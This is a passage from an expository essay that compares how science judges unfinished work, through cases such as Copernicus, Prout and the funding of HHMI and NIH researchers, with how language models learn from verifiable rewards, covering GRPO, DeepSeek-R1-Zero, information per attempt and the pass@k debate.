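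An archive helps only if somebody finds the right entries. By 1976, the literature already contained both a DNA-copying scheme that needed repeated heating and an enzyme that could tolerate heat. Go-Explore can use a rule to pick cells from its archive, but a chemist with an unsolved problem has to know which of several million papers to read.

Scientists can also find new goals for their work after it is done. A reinforcement learning program normally has a fixed reward, so an attempt that misses the goal counts as a failure. Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, instead treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. A robot that pushes a puck to the wrong spot can still learn to push a puck to that spot. This resembles Walpolian serendipity, but the new goals come from a set that the designer has defined.

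### Failed projects and replaceable discoveries

All three backward studies started from successful technologies, so they are subject to survivorship bias and could not include projects that produced nothing. They show how often successful technologies drew on undirected research, but not how often such research leads to a successful technology, which is what a funder needs to know.

Undirected research made up 70% of the events behind the innovations in TRACES, but its credit for a success also depends on a missing number, its share of all research at the time. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure credit by comparing how common an action is in successful attempts with how common it is in all attempts. By this measure, the credit for undirected research would be 1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0 if it also made up 70% of all research, and 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.5 if it made up 35%.

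Project Hindsight did compare funders in this way. Between 1945 and 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. The Department had directly or indirectly paid for about 95% of the knowledge its weapons used, much more than its share of the spending. This supports the claim that the Department funded work relevant to its needs, but it provides little evidence about undirected research, whose results may have gone mainly to users outside the military.

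Another weakness of the histories of individual discoveries is that somebody else might have made the same discovery. *Taq* was not the only possible enzyme for PCR. Suppliers soon sold one from a related species, *Thermus thermophilus*, and later added others from different heat-loving microbes. Yellowstone was not the only possible source either. *Complete Genome Sequence of Thermus aquaticus Y51MC23* mentions *Thermus* strains from hot-water heaters. If Brock had chosen another research topic, biochemists at Cetus might have found a suitable enzyme a little later. If so, the value of his work to PCR was that it made such an enzyme available sooner.

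But some of these alternatives may exist only because of Brock. People may have looked for bacteria in water heaters because his papers had shown that such bacteria could live there. However, *The Thermococcales as a model system* points out that many descriptions of life in extreme conditions predate him, so he was not the only possible starting point. The existence of a substitute shows that a particular enzyme was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the earlier research was.

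Simultaneous discoveries provide better evidence because the discoverers did not rely on each other's results. But Yaqub cites a suggestion that scientists sometimes make two findings seem more alike than they were when settling a dispute over who came first.

In CRISPR research, three groups found the virus matches in 2005, and two groups directed Cas9 to chosen DNA in 2012. This is strong evidence that without any one of these groups, the same result would probably have appeared within months or a few years. All of them relied on the earlier descriptions of the repeats. Without those descriptions, the delay might have been much longer, but nobody can calculate its length from the one history that took place.

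## How science judges work before its results are in

A funder in 1970 could not know that anyone would ever need an enzyme from *Thermus aquaticus*, but still had to decide which microbiologists to support. Funders, journals and universities base such decisions on early signs, like how well a theory fits the data, what other experts think of a proposal, or how often people cite a paper in its first few years. In reinforcement learning terms, these signs are proxy rewards.

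### Theories that looked no better than their rivals

The most obvious early sign of a theory's worth is the accuracy of its predictions. In 1543, accuracy gave astronomers no reason to adopt Copernicus's model, in which the Earth and the other planets move around the Sun. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in his 2026 essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that Copernicus's model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's much older Earth-centred one. Historians often describe the two as about equally accurate, which would still have been no reason to switch.

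Copernicus's model was not simpler either. In Ptolemy's model, each planet moved at a steady rate around a point away from the centre of its circle, which roughly reproduces the uneven speed of a real, elliptical orbit. Copernicus rejected this device on principle and, as Patel explains, had to add extra small circles to replace it.

One test even seemed to count against him. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, which is called *stellar parallax*. Astronomers looked for this shift and saw nothing, so either the Earth stood still or the stars were very far away. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured the shift in 1838. It was about a third of an arcsecond, nearly 200 times smaller than the one arcminute that Tycho Brahe's instruments could resolve in the late sixteenth century.

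Copernicus's model had the advantage of explaining why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In his model this has to happen whenever the Earth overtakes an outer planet or an inner planet overtakes the Earth, while Ptolemy had to build the backward motion in separately. The new model also implied that Venus would show a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Brahe had proposed a compromise in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, and it implied the same phases, so Galileo's observation counted against Ptolemy without deciding between Brahe and Copernicus.

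Astronomers accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun before Bessel reported a yearly shift in a star's position in 1838. Patel concludes that they used judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can fully put into words. This is partly right, but they also had better evidence than his account suggests. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, explained the planets' orbits and falling objects with the same law. In 1729, James Bradley reported a different yearly shift in the stars' positions, which the Earth's motion causes. This was direct evidence more than a century before Bessel's, although it still came 186 years after Copernicus's book.

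Better data made William Prout's good idea look worse. In 1815, he proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Patel says Prout's followers first blamed impurities, which no chemical reaction could remove, and then suggested allowing simple fractions. More precise measurements gave 35.46, which is not a simple fraction.

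Almost a century after Prout's proposal, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of *isotopes*, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in mass. About 76% of chlorine atoms have a mass near 35 and 24% have a mass near 37, so the average is about 35.5 (0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37). Prout was only partly right, since the masses of isotopes are close to whole numbers but not exactly whole. His idea contained an important truth, but a reward for fitting the measured weights would have fallen as the measurements improved.

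### Two missing planets

Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there.

Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions. The whole ellipse turned 43 arcseconds (about 0.01 degrees) per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain. Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for a planet they named Vulcan, which does not exist. In 1915, Einstein explained the extra turning with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory.

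When the searches began, the reasoning was equally good in both cases. A failed search for Vulcan didn't prove that the planet didn't exist, and its strength as evidence depended on how likely astronomers were to miss a real planet. Suppose an astronomer starts with even odds that Vulcan exists and thinks each search would miss it 30% of the time. After three failed searches, the probability that it exists is 0.3³ ÷ (0.3³ + 1), or about 3%. A colleague with the same starting odds who thinks the Sun's glare would hide the planet 90% of the time still gives it 42%. Both have calculated correctly, and they disagree only about how often a search would miss the planet. Neither calculation includes general relativity, which nobody had proposed yet.

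### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested around 1970 that we should judge a series of theories over time instead of a single theory at one moment. He called such a series a *research programme*. It has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets, that they change when an observation does not fit.

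A programme is *progressive* if these changes predict new facts and at least some of the predictions prove correct. It is *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate known facts. Adding Neptune was progressive because it predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, and they found one there. Adding Vulcan also predicted where they would find a planet, and the two cases differed only in that the searches for Vulcan found none.

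Patel describes how a Newtonian could continue after failing to find a predicted planet. The planet might be too small for existing telescopes, a cloud of dust might hide it, or a magnetic field might disturb the instruments. Finding any of these would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, so it was reasonable to look. It would take decades to see whether these added hypotheses had led to discoveries or merely protected the theory.

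Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, as Prout's did, and that staying with one isn't irrational. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out, because a supporter can always ask for a little longer. Lakatos replied that scientists may persist as long as they admit how badly their programme is doing, and that journals and funders may turn them away. Funders can therefore use this standard, but a funder who followed it in the 1880s would probably have rejected Prout's supporters.

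### Patel's argument about verifiable rewards

Patel uses these cases to question a common view of AI and science. Language models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where developers can train them by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), because a program can check the result. Science also tests its claims, so it might seem to be the next subject in which the method will work well. Patel's argument against this has four parts:

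1. The test of a major theory can take decades or centuries.
2. In the meantime, the theory that turns out to be better may make worse predictions.
3. An experiment often leaves several explanations standing. Physicists in the 1880s took the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the *ether* (the supposed carrier of light), as evidence against one theory of the ether. It was Einstein who discarded the ether altogether.
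4. Scientists nevertheless choose between theories long before the tests are complete, using judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a reward.

He concludes that developers cannot easily train a model to make major conceptual breakthroughs. He adds that a community of AI scientists would need members with different and stubborn preferences, including some who keep unpopular ideas alive for decades.

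Patel also suggests that the lack of a decisive test may have delayed some ideas. Natural selection seems simpler than Newton's physics, yet *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, 172 years after the *Principia*. Newton could check his theory against the Moon's orbit, whereas Darwin had to gather a lot of indirect evidence. But Patel also notes that Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea at about the same time, and that both credited Charles Lyell's geology, which allowed enough time for evolution to work. If they needed Lyell's 1830 book and other recent findings, natural selection came late largely because that earlier work didn't exist yet.

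Most research does not replace a fundamental theory. One reader who replied to Patel asks which kind of science he means, since some of the most valuable work is in biology, where experiments can be fairly quick. The histories above also include problems with quick answers. In 1846, astronomers could check Le Verrier's predicted position for Neptune by looking at the sky, even though nobody could have scored Newton's whole theory.

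According to another reply, however, much of nature provides data slowly, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an unusually favourable case. Evolution has produced a vast number of different proteins that fold quickly and reliably. Biologists who study human ageing have no comparable supply of results.

A third reader thinks scientists' disagreement about what the reward should be is a bigger problem than delay. Copernicus's supporters and opponents could agree on how accurate each model was and still disagree about how much accuracy mattered compared with a natural explanation of the planets' backward motion. A verifier has to fix that weighting in advance. This objection is stronger than Patel's first point because faster experiments would not answer it.

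Nobody can reliably score a change of fundamental theory when a scientist proposes it, and a score based only on existing data may favour the wrong side. This does not mean that a model trained on quick problems will be bad at making such changes. Copernicus and Einstein also learned their judgement from problems whose answers came much sooner, and somehow applied it to questions without quick answers. Whether language models can do the same is an empirical question that the history of astronomy cannot settle.

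The case for stubbornness is also weaker than it looks. Prout's followers and the believers in Vulcan were equally persistent, but we admire only Prout's followers, because their idea recovered. Patel proposes supporting all the programmes at once, because nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. That works for a few rival theories of planetary motion, but a funder with money for one application in five has to choose.

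### Citations in the first three years

Funders often use citations to help decide what to fund, and citations arrive much sooner than a verdict on a theory. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examined whether early citations are a good guide for judging unusual work, following 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in all disciplines, over 14 years.

Wang and colleagues counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and pairs from more distant areas of research raised its score more. Only 11% of the articles had a new pair. They called an article *highly novel* if its score was in the top 1% of its field and *moderately novel* if it had a new pair but a lower score. The table compares highly novel articles with similar articles that had no new pairs.

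| Measure | Highly novel articles |
|---|---|
| Spread of citation counts over 14 years | 15% wider |
| Odds of being in the top 1% most cited after 14 years | 40% higher |
| Odds that a top-1% article cites them, given equal citations | 26% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal (roughly, its average citations per recent article) | 18% lower |

In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year on, they were more likely to be, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel articles had a significant advantage only after at least nine years. Wang and colleagues note that standard indicators count citations over only two or three years. For a funder looking for future top-1% articles, such a count is a deceptive reward, because it favours less novel work.

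Some of the delay may occur because many of an article's eventual readers work in other fields. Highly novel articles were more likely to become top-cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. A panel of experts from the author's field may therefore miss much of an article's eventual use, as the first readers of some "sleeping beauties" probably did.

Rewarding novelty directly would be a poor solution. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, 40% higher odds give a highly novel article only about a 1.4% chance. Authors could easily raise their scores by citing an unrelated journal. The measure also misses many kinds of originality, because an article that reports a surprising experiment but cites the usual journals counts as having no novelty.

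The study also judges early citations against late ones. Late citations are probably a better sign of importance, because more researchers have had time to try the work, but they are still a proxy. An article can attract thousands of citations without leading to anything useful, or contribute to a practical invention even though few researchers cite it.

### Paying for late success

If early results are misleading, a funder can wait longer before judging. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work. They advised him to drop the third, which aimed to change specific genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never reach its matching place. Capecchi put most of his effort into the third project anyway. Four years later he had strong evidence that it worked, and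 in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the methods that grew out of it.

By his own account, the laboratory would have lost its NIH funding if the evidence had not arrived in time. In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso published a model of this problem in which a person can repeat a familiar method or try a new one whose chance of success is unknown. In the model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

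A simplified example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose a researcher has two grant periods. An established line of work succeeds in 90% of periods, and each success is worth 1 to the funder. A new approach has a 10% chance of being right, in which case it succeeds in both periods and each success is worth 6. If it is wrong, it fails in the first period and the researcher returns to the established line for the second.

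The funder should prefer the new approach, which is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.01 on average, compared with 1.8 for the established line. The researcher's choice depends on how the funder pays.

| Payment rule | Established line | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per success, funding ends after an early failure | 1.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 per success, funding continues | 1.80 | 1.01 |
| Value of the second result only, funding ends after an early failure | 0.81 | 0.60 |
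| Value of the second result only, funding continues | 0.90 | 1.41 |

Only the last rule makes the new approach the better choice for the researcher. A fixed salary would also tolerate failure, but it would pay the same to someone who did no work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) adds two points from the model. The funder should promise not to end the funding after a poor start, even if ending it would look sensible at that point. The researcher should also get prompt feedback, to avoid wasting time on ideas that are not working.

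The last rule works only if the funder can see by the end of the second period that a result is worth 6. If the value appears thirty years later, the funder cannot base a grant on it. The rule also works because people respond to rewards they have not yet received. A researcher who reads the rule can change plans the same day, but a policy-gradient method changes its policy only after some attempts have earned the reward. Delaying the reward may therefore encourage a person to explore and make the same task harder for a program to learn.

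### A comparison of two kinds of funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research foundation, has run a programme that closely matches Manso's recommendations. HHMI typically appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It supports "people, not projects", so scientists can drop an idea that fails, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant for a single project lasts three years, and its renewal depends much more on results.

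Azoulay and colleagues compared the two in a study whose final version appeared in 2011. They started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants, mostly from the NIH. After removing anyone without a comparable scientist in the other group, they had 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners.

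They then estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, funding, field and other characteristics. A prize winner with a 50% chance counted fully in the comparison, while one with a 20% chance counted a quarter as much. Their preferred method also compared the change in each scientist's output after the appointment date, which removes any constant difference in ability.

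By this estimate, the HHMI programme raised the number of publications by 39%. It raised the number of articles among the 5% most cited of their year by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35% more articles that ranked below their least-cited paper from before their appointment. We would expect this if they took more risks, but it is harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked better scientists.

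The size of the effect is uncertain. The 97% estimate for top-1% articles has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%, based on the reported standard error. A simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44%.

The two groups performed almost equally for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI investigators began to pull ahead only after four or five. A funder who evaluated the programme after one typical NIH grant period would have seen no benefit, much like a funder who counted the citations of novel articles after three years. HHMI's reviews allowed for this delay. Publications in the first term did not significantly affect the chance of a first renewal, but those in the second term clearly raised the chance of another.

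Matching cannot rule out that HHMI's expert panels noticed a willingness to take risks that did not yet show in the scientists' records. Scientists who like risk cannot simply apply, because universities nominate the candidates, but the universities might notice this trait too. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. HHMI investigators had more money than NIH-funded researchers and did not publish more papers per dollar. They received detailed advice from leading scientists, too. The appointment itself may have led people to cite them more. The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* describes another study by Azoulay and collaborators, in which citations to some already published papers rose just after one of the authors joined HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues consider this effect too small to explain their results.

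The study is therefore good evidence that the whole package helped a group of already outstanding scientists, and weaker evidence for any single part of it. It gives little reason to think the average applicant would respond the same way. HHMI also could not easily offer advice of the same quality to thousands more people, because that advice depends on the time of a few experts.

### Which experiments biomedical scientists choose

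A reward that suits each scientist's career can also lead scientists as a group to choose experiments poorly. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues represented scientific knowledge as a network and science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover it. In the biomedical version, the points are molecules and the links are the relationships between them. They used millions of articles published over 30 years to work out how scientists choose which part of the network to study next.

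"Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery" found that biomedical scientists mostly explore close to molecules that are already central and well known. This probably helps their careers, but it slows the discovery of other links in the network of relationships between molecules. This slows discovery most in mature fields, where riskier and less repetitive experiments would uncover those links faster.

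Repetition alone can cause such a loss. Suppose 100 laboratories each run one of 100 possible experiments. If they divide the list between them, they complete all 100. If each chooses at random, they complete about 63 different ones. If half of them choose at random among the ten most famous molecules and the other half among the remaining 90, the total falls to about 48.

Repeating an experiment can be useful because a second laboratory can show that the first made a mistake. Central molecules may also deserve more attention if they matter to more diseases. A score for how quickly scientists uncover the network leaves out both benefits, so their actual choices may be somewhat better than the result suggests.

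*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examined which published facts about compounds, genes and diseases scientists later combined into new discoveries. Scientists combined only a small percentage of these facts, and did so faster when the facts were close together in the citation network.

AI systems could make this problem better or worse. A program that keeps a record of every experiment could assign a different one to each laboratory. But a reader who replied to Patel complains that current models have very similar personalities. If a hundred copies of one model rank the possible experiments in the same order and each runs the top one, they will all run the same experiment.

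## Language models trained only on whether the final answer is right

A language model can learn from verifiable rewards without anyone judging which of its ideas are promising. One well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program could check, and left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

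### Comparing sixteen answers

The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), is a descendant of REINFORCE. It works as follows:

1. The model writes G answers to the same question. DeepSeek used G = 16.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The advantage of each answer is its reward relative to the group, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G), where std is the standard deviation.
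4. The update changes the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answer i according to Aᵢ.

The group's mean reward replaces the baseline b. Ignoring the format reward, if 1 of the 16 answers is right, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the right answer has an advantage of +3.9 and each wrong one −0.26. If 8 answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a right answer changes the policy more when right answers are rare.

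GRPO also limits how fast the policy changes in two ways. It stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once that change passes a set limit, and it penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest policy every 400 updates.

Every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, including those in a false start that the model later abandoned. A value function could in principle distinguish these tokens from the useful ones, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer because a long answer often revises or contradicts its earlier parts. PPO uses a value function, and at its usual setting it did considerably worse than GRPO in a test on mathematics problems. It came close only with a setting that relies on the final reward instead of predictions about later tokens.

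### When every answer is wrong

If all 16 answers fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of answers a zero-advantage group. The question then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, however much computation the answers took. The same happens if all 16 answers are right, but then the model has little left to learn about the question.

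If each answer passes with probability p, all 16 answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^16, which is 85% at a pass rate of 1% and 98% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model has to write about 63 groups on average, or 1,000 answers, to get one group that contains a success.

DeepSeek's model started well above this level on many questions. If its pass rate on every question had equaled its AIME average of 15.6%, only about 7% of groups would have contained no correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Pre-training had therefore already done much of the exploration, as a better starting policy did in the 20-step chain.

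### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory gives a more general measure of how much a pass-or-fail result can teach. The average information in one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is highest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. Pre-training instead shows the model the right next token, which provides −log₂ p bits if the model had given that token a probability of p. The table compares the two for a question with a one-token answer.

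| Probability of the right answer | Information from pass or fail | Information from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

A model can learn the most from seeing the answer when it is bad at a task, which is also when it can learn the least from a pass-or-fail result.

Most answers are also much longer than one token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its single bit. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which would provide roughly a millionth as much information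 per token as pre-training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates, each based on 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so it produced about 5.3 million answers. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so the results contain at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training contained about eight million times as much information. But training on these results still raised the AIME score fivefold, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model will improve at a particular task.

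Ord points out that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pre-training concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn in either kind of training.

A graded reward can also carry more than one bit. If a program has to pass 20 tests, the number it passes has 21 possible values, or up to 4.4 bits. Ord accepts this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a single score. A few bits would still be several times what a pass-or-fail result provides, and the advantage is greatest on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt fails but some come closer than others.

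Ord suspects that the low information content limits breadth rather than depth, so models will improve greatly on the tasks developers train them on and much less on others. This is plausible but hard to test, because developers choose training tasks that overlap with the benchmarks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on other subjects can improve a model's mathematics, which is some evidence against a strict version of Ord's view. The paper attributes this improvement to what the model learned in pre-training, which such training mostly draws on.

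### How performance grows with more training

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also from 2025, Ord estimates how much computation this kind of training needs. He uses OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. They plot the AIME score against computation on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much for answering, which lets the model reason for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%.

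The line for training is about half as steep as the line for reasoning. Ord concludes that increasing training 10,000-fold produces the same gain as increasing reasoning 100-fold. A later chart, which includes OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

These increases were affordable because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the total training cost. When it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive.

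He also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is much less certain because it relies on an estimate of how much reasoning time is equivalent to a given amount of pre-training, and one of the two studies he cites for that estimate is about board games. The other estimates come mainly from one company's charts of one mathematics competition, and a percentage score must level off as it approaches 100%.

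The low information per token does not fully explain these results either, a point Ord has since conceded to a critic. If the model learned a thousandth as much from each token, the line on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but keep the same slope. Longer answers explain the slope better. Suppose the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of updates so far. The total computation then grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times as much computation allows only 10 times as many updates. This alone would halve the slope, and developers could avoid some of the loss by keeping answers shorter.

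The effects of training and reasoning time are also hard to separate. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it probably came from, and found that most of the improvement depended on reasoning for about 30 times as long. But the earlier model could not make good use of that much extra reasoning without reinforcement learning.

### Why self-play worked in Go

Go programs also learned from a single result at the end of a long game. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, started with random play and became stronger than any human player. If it had begun by playing a champion, it would have lost every game and had almost nothing to learn from.

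The program played against itself instead, so its opponent was always equally strong. Each side won about half the games, from the first random moves to superhuman play, so every result carried close to one bit of information.

AlphaGo Zero's success depended on search as well as self-play. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and it trained its network to choose the moves that the search rated highest, so it had something to learn from at every move. The search was possible because the rules of Go are simple and a computer can simulate them exactly.

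Research has no opponent whose strength automatically matches the program's. Developers can imitate one by choosing questions of suitable difficulty, as Cai and colleagues did. They first measured how many attempts a model needed for each question. They then showed it a stronger model's solutions to a few questions near or just beyond the limit of its ability, and continued with GRPO on a suitable range of questions. After three rounds, the share of problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The method depends on a teacher that can solve the questions, so it would need another source of help for a problem nobody has solved.

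### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a pass rate of p on a problem, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a pass rate of 1%, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts.

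Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

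A model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems in one benchmark, the original model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training had added no fundamentally new reasoning, but left open whether much more training would.

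Researchers at NVIDIA took the opposite view. In a 2025 project called ProRL, they trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved. Liu, Diao and colleagues continued the work on prolonged training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025).

The result partly depends on how familiar the task is. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that training enabled models to solve Zebra puzzles they could not solve before. These logic puzzles are probably less common in pre-training data than mathematics or code. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model had solved only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each.

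*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest example of reinforcement learning teaching a model a new ability. The original model never completely solved any of the puzzles in the family used for training, so pass-or-fail rewards alone would have taught it nothing. Training therefore began with a more informative reward that did not require a complete solution, then switched to pass or fail. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

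### What the 2026 studies add

Two studies from 2026 explain much of the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes over the same mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, its score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

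Most of the updates came from problems the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256. Further training on that problem therefore can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

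This result is compatible with the earlier point that a group in which every answer fails gives no learning signal in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1. If a method does not subtract the mean, that reward makes the failed answers less likely and other answers more likely, so a group of failures can still change the policy.

They also found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable all along, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

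In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the original models' lead at large k could be due to chance. Among nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer supported after a correction for testing several models. The length limit also distorted the comparison, because unfinished answers counted as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model failed to finish 31% of its answers, compared with 12% after training.

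Yang then used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Score with one attempt, before and after training | Change with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% → 80% | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | −0.1 points |

Only the two smaller models had a statistically supported loss. One of them was ProRL, so prolonged training did not prevent the loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a small model with GRPO in four ways. All four versions fell behind the original at about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096.

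The losses came from a small group of problems. Before training, the model that became ProRL solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the original models could solve, the trained models gave the same wrong answer almost every time. REINFORCE can likewise converge on the worse of two actions.

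Most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their findings may not apply to the largest models. For small models, the evidence suggests that training mostly increases how often the model produces solutions it could already find, eliminates a few rare ones, and can add new ones when the model receives some reward on problems beyond its current ability.

Losing a few rare solutions matters little to someone who wants one reliable answer, but more in research, where a single success in a thousand attempts can be valuable if a program can recognise it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends separate training goals for preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones.

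### Much longer tasks in little more than a year

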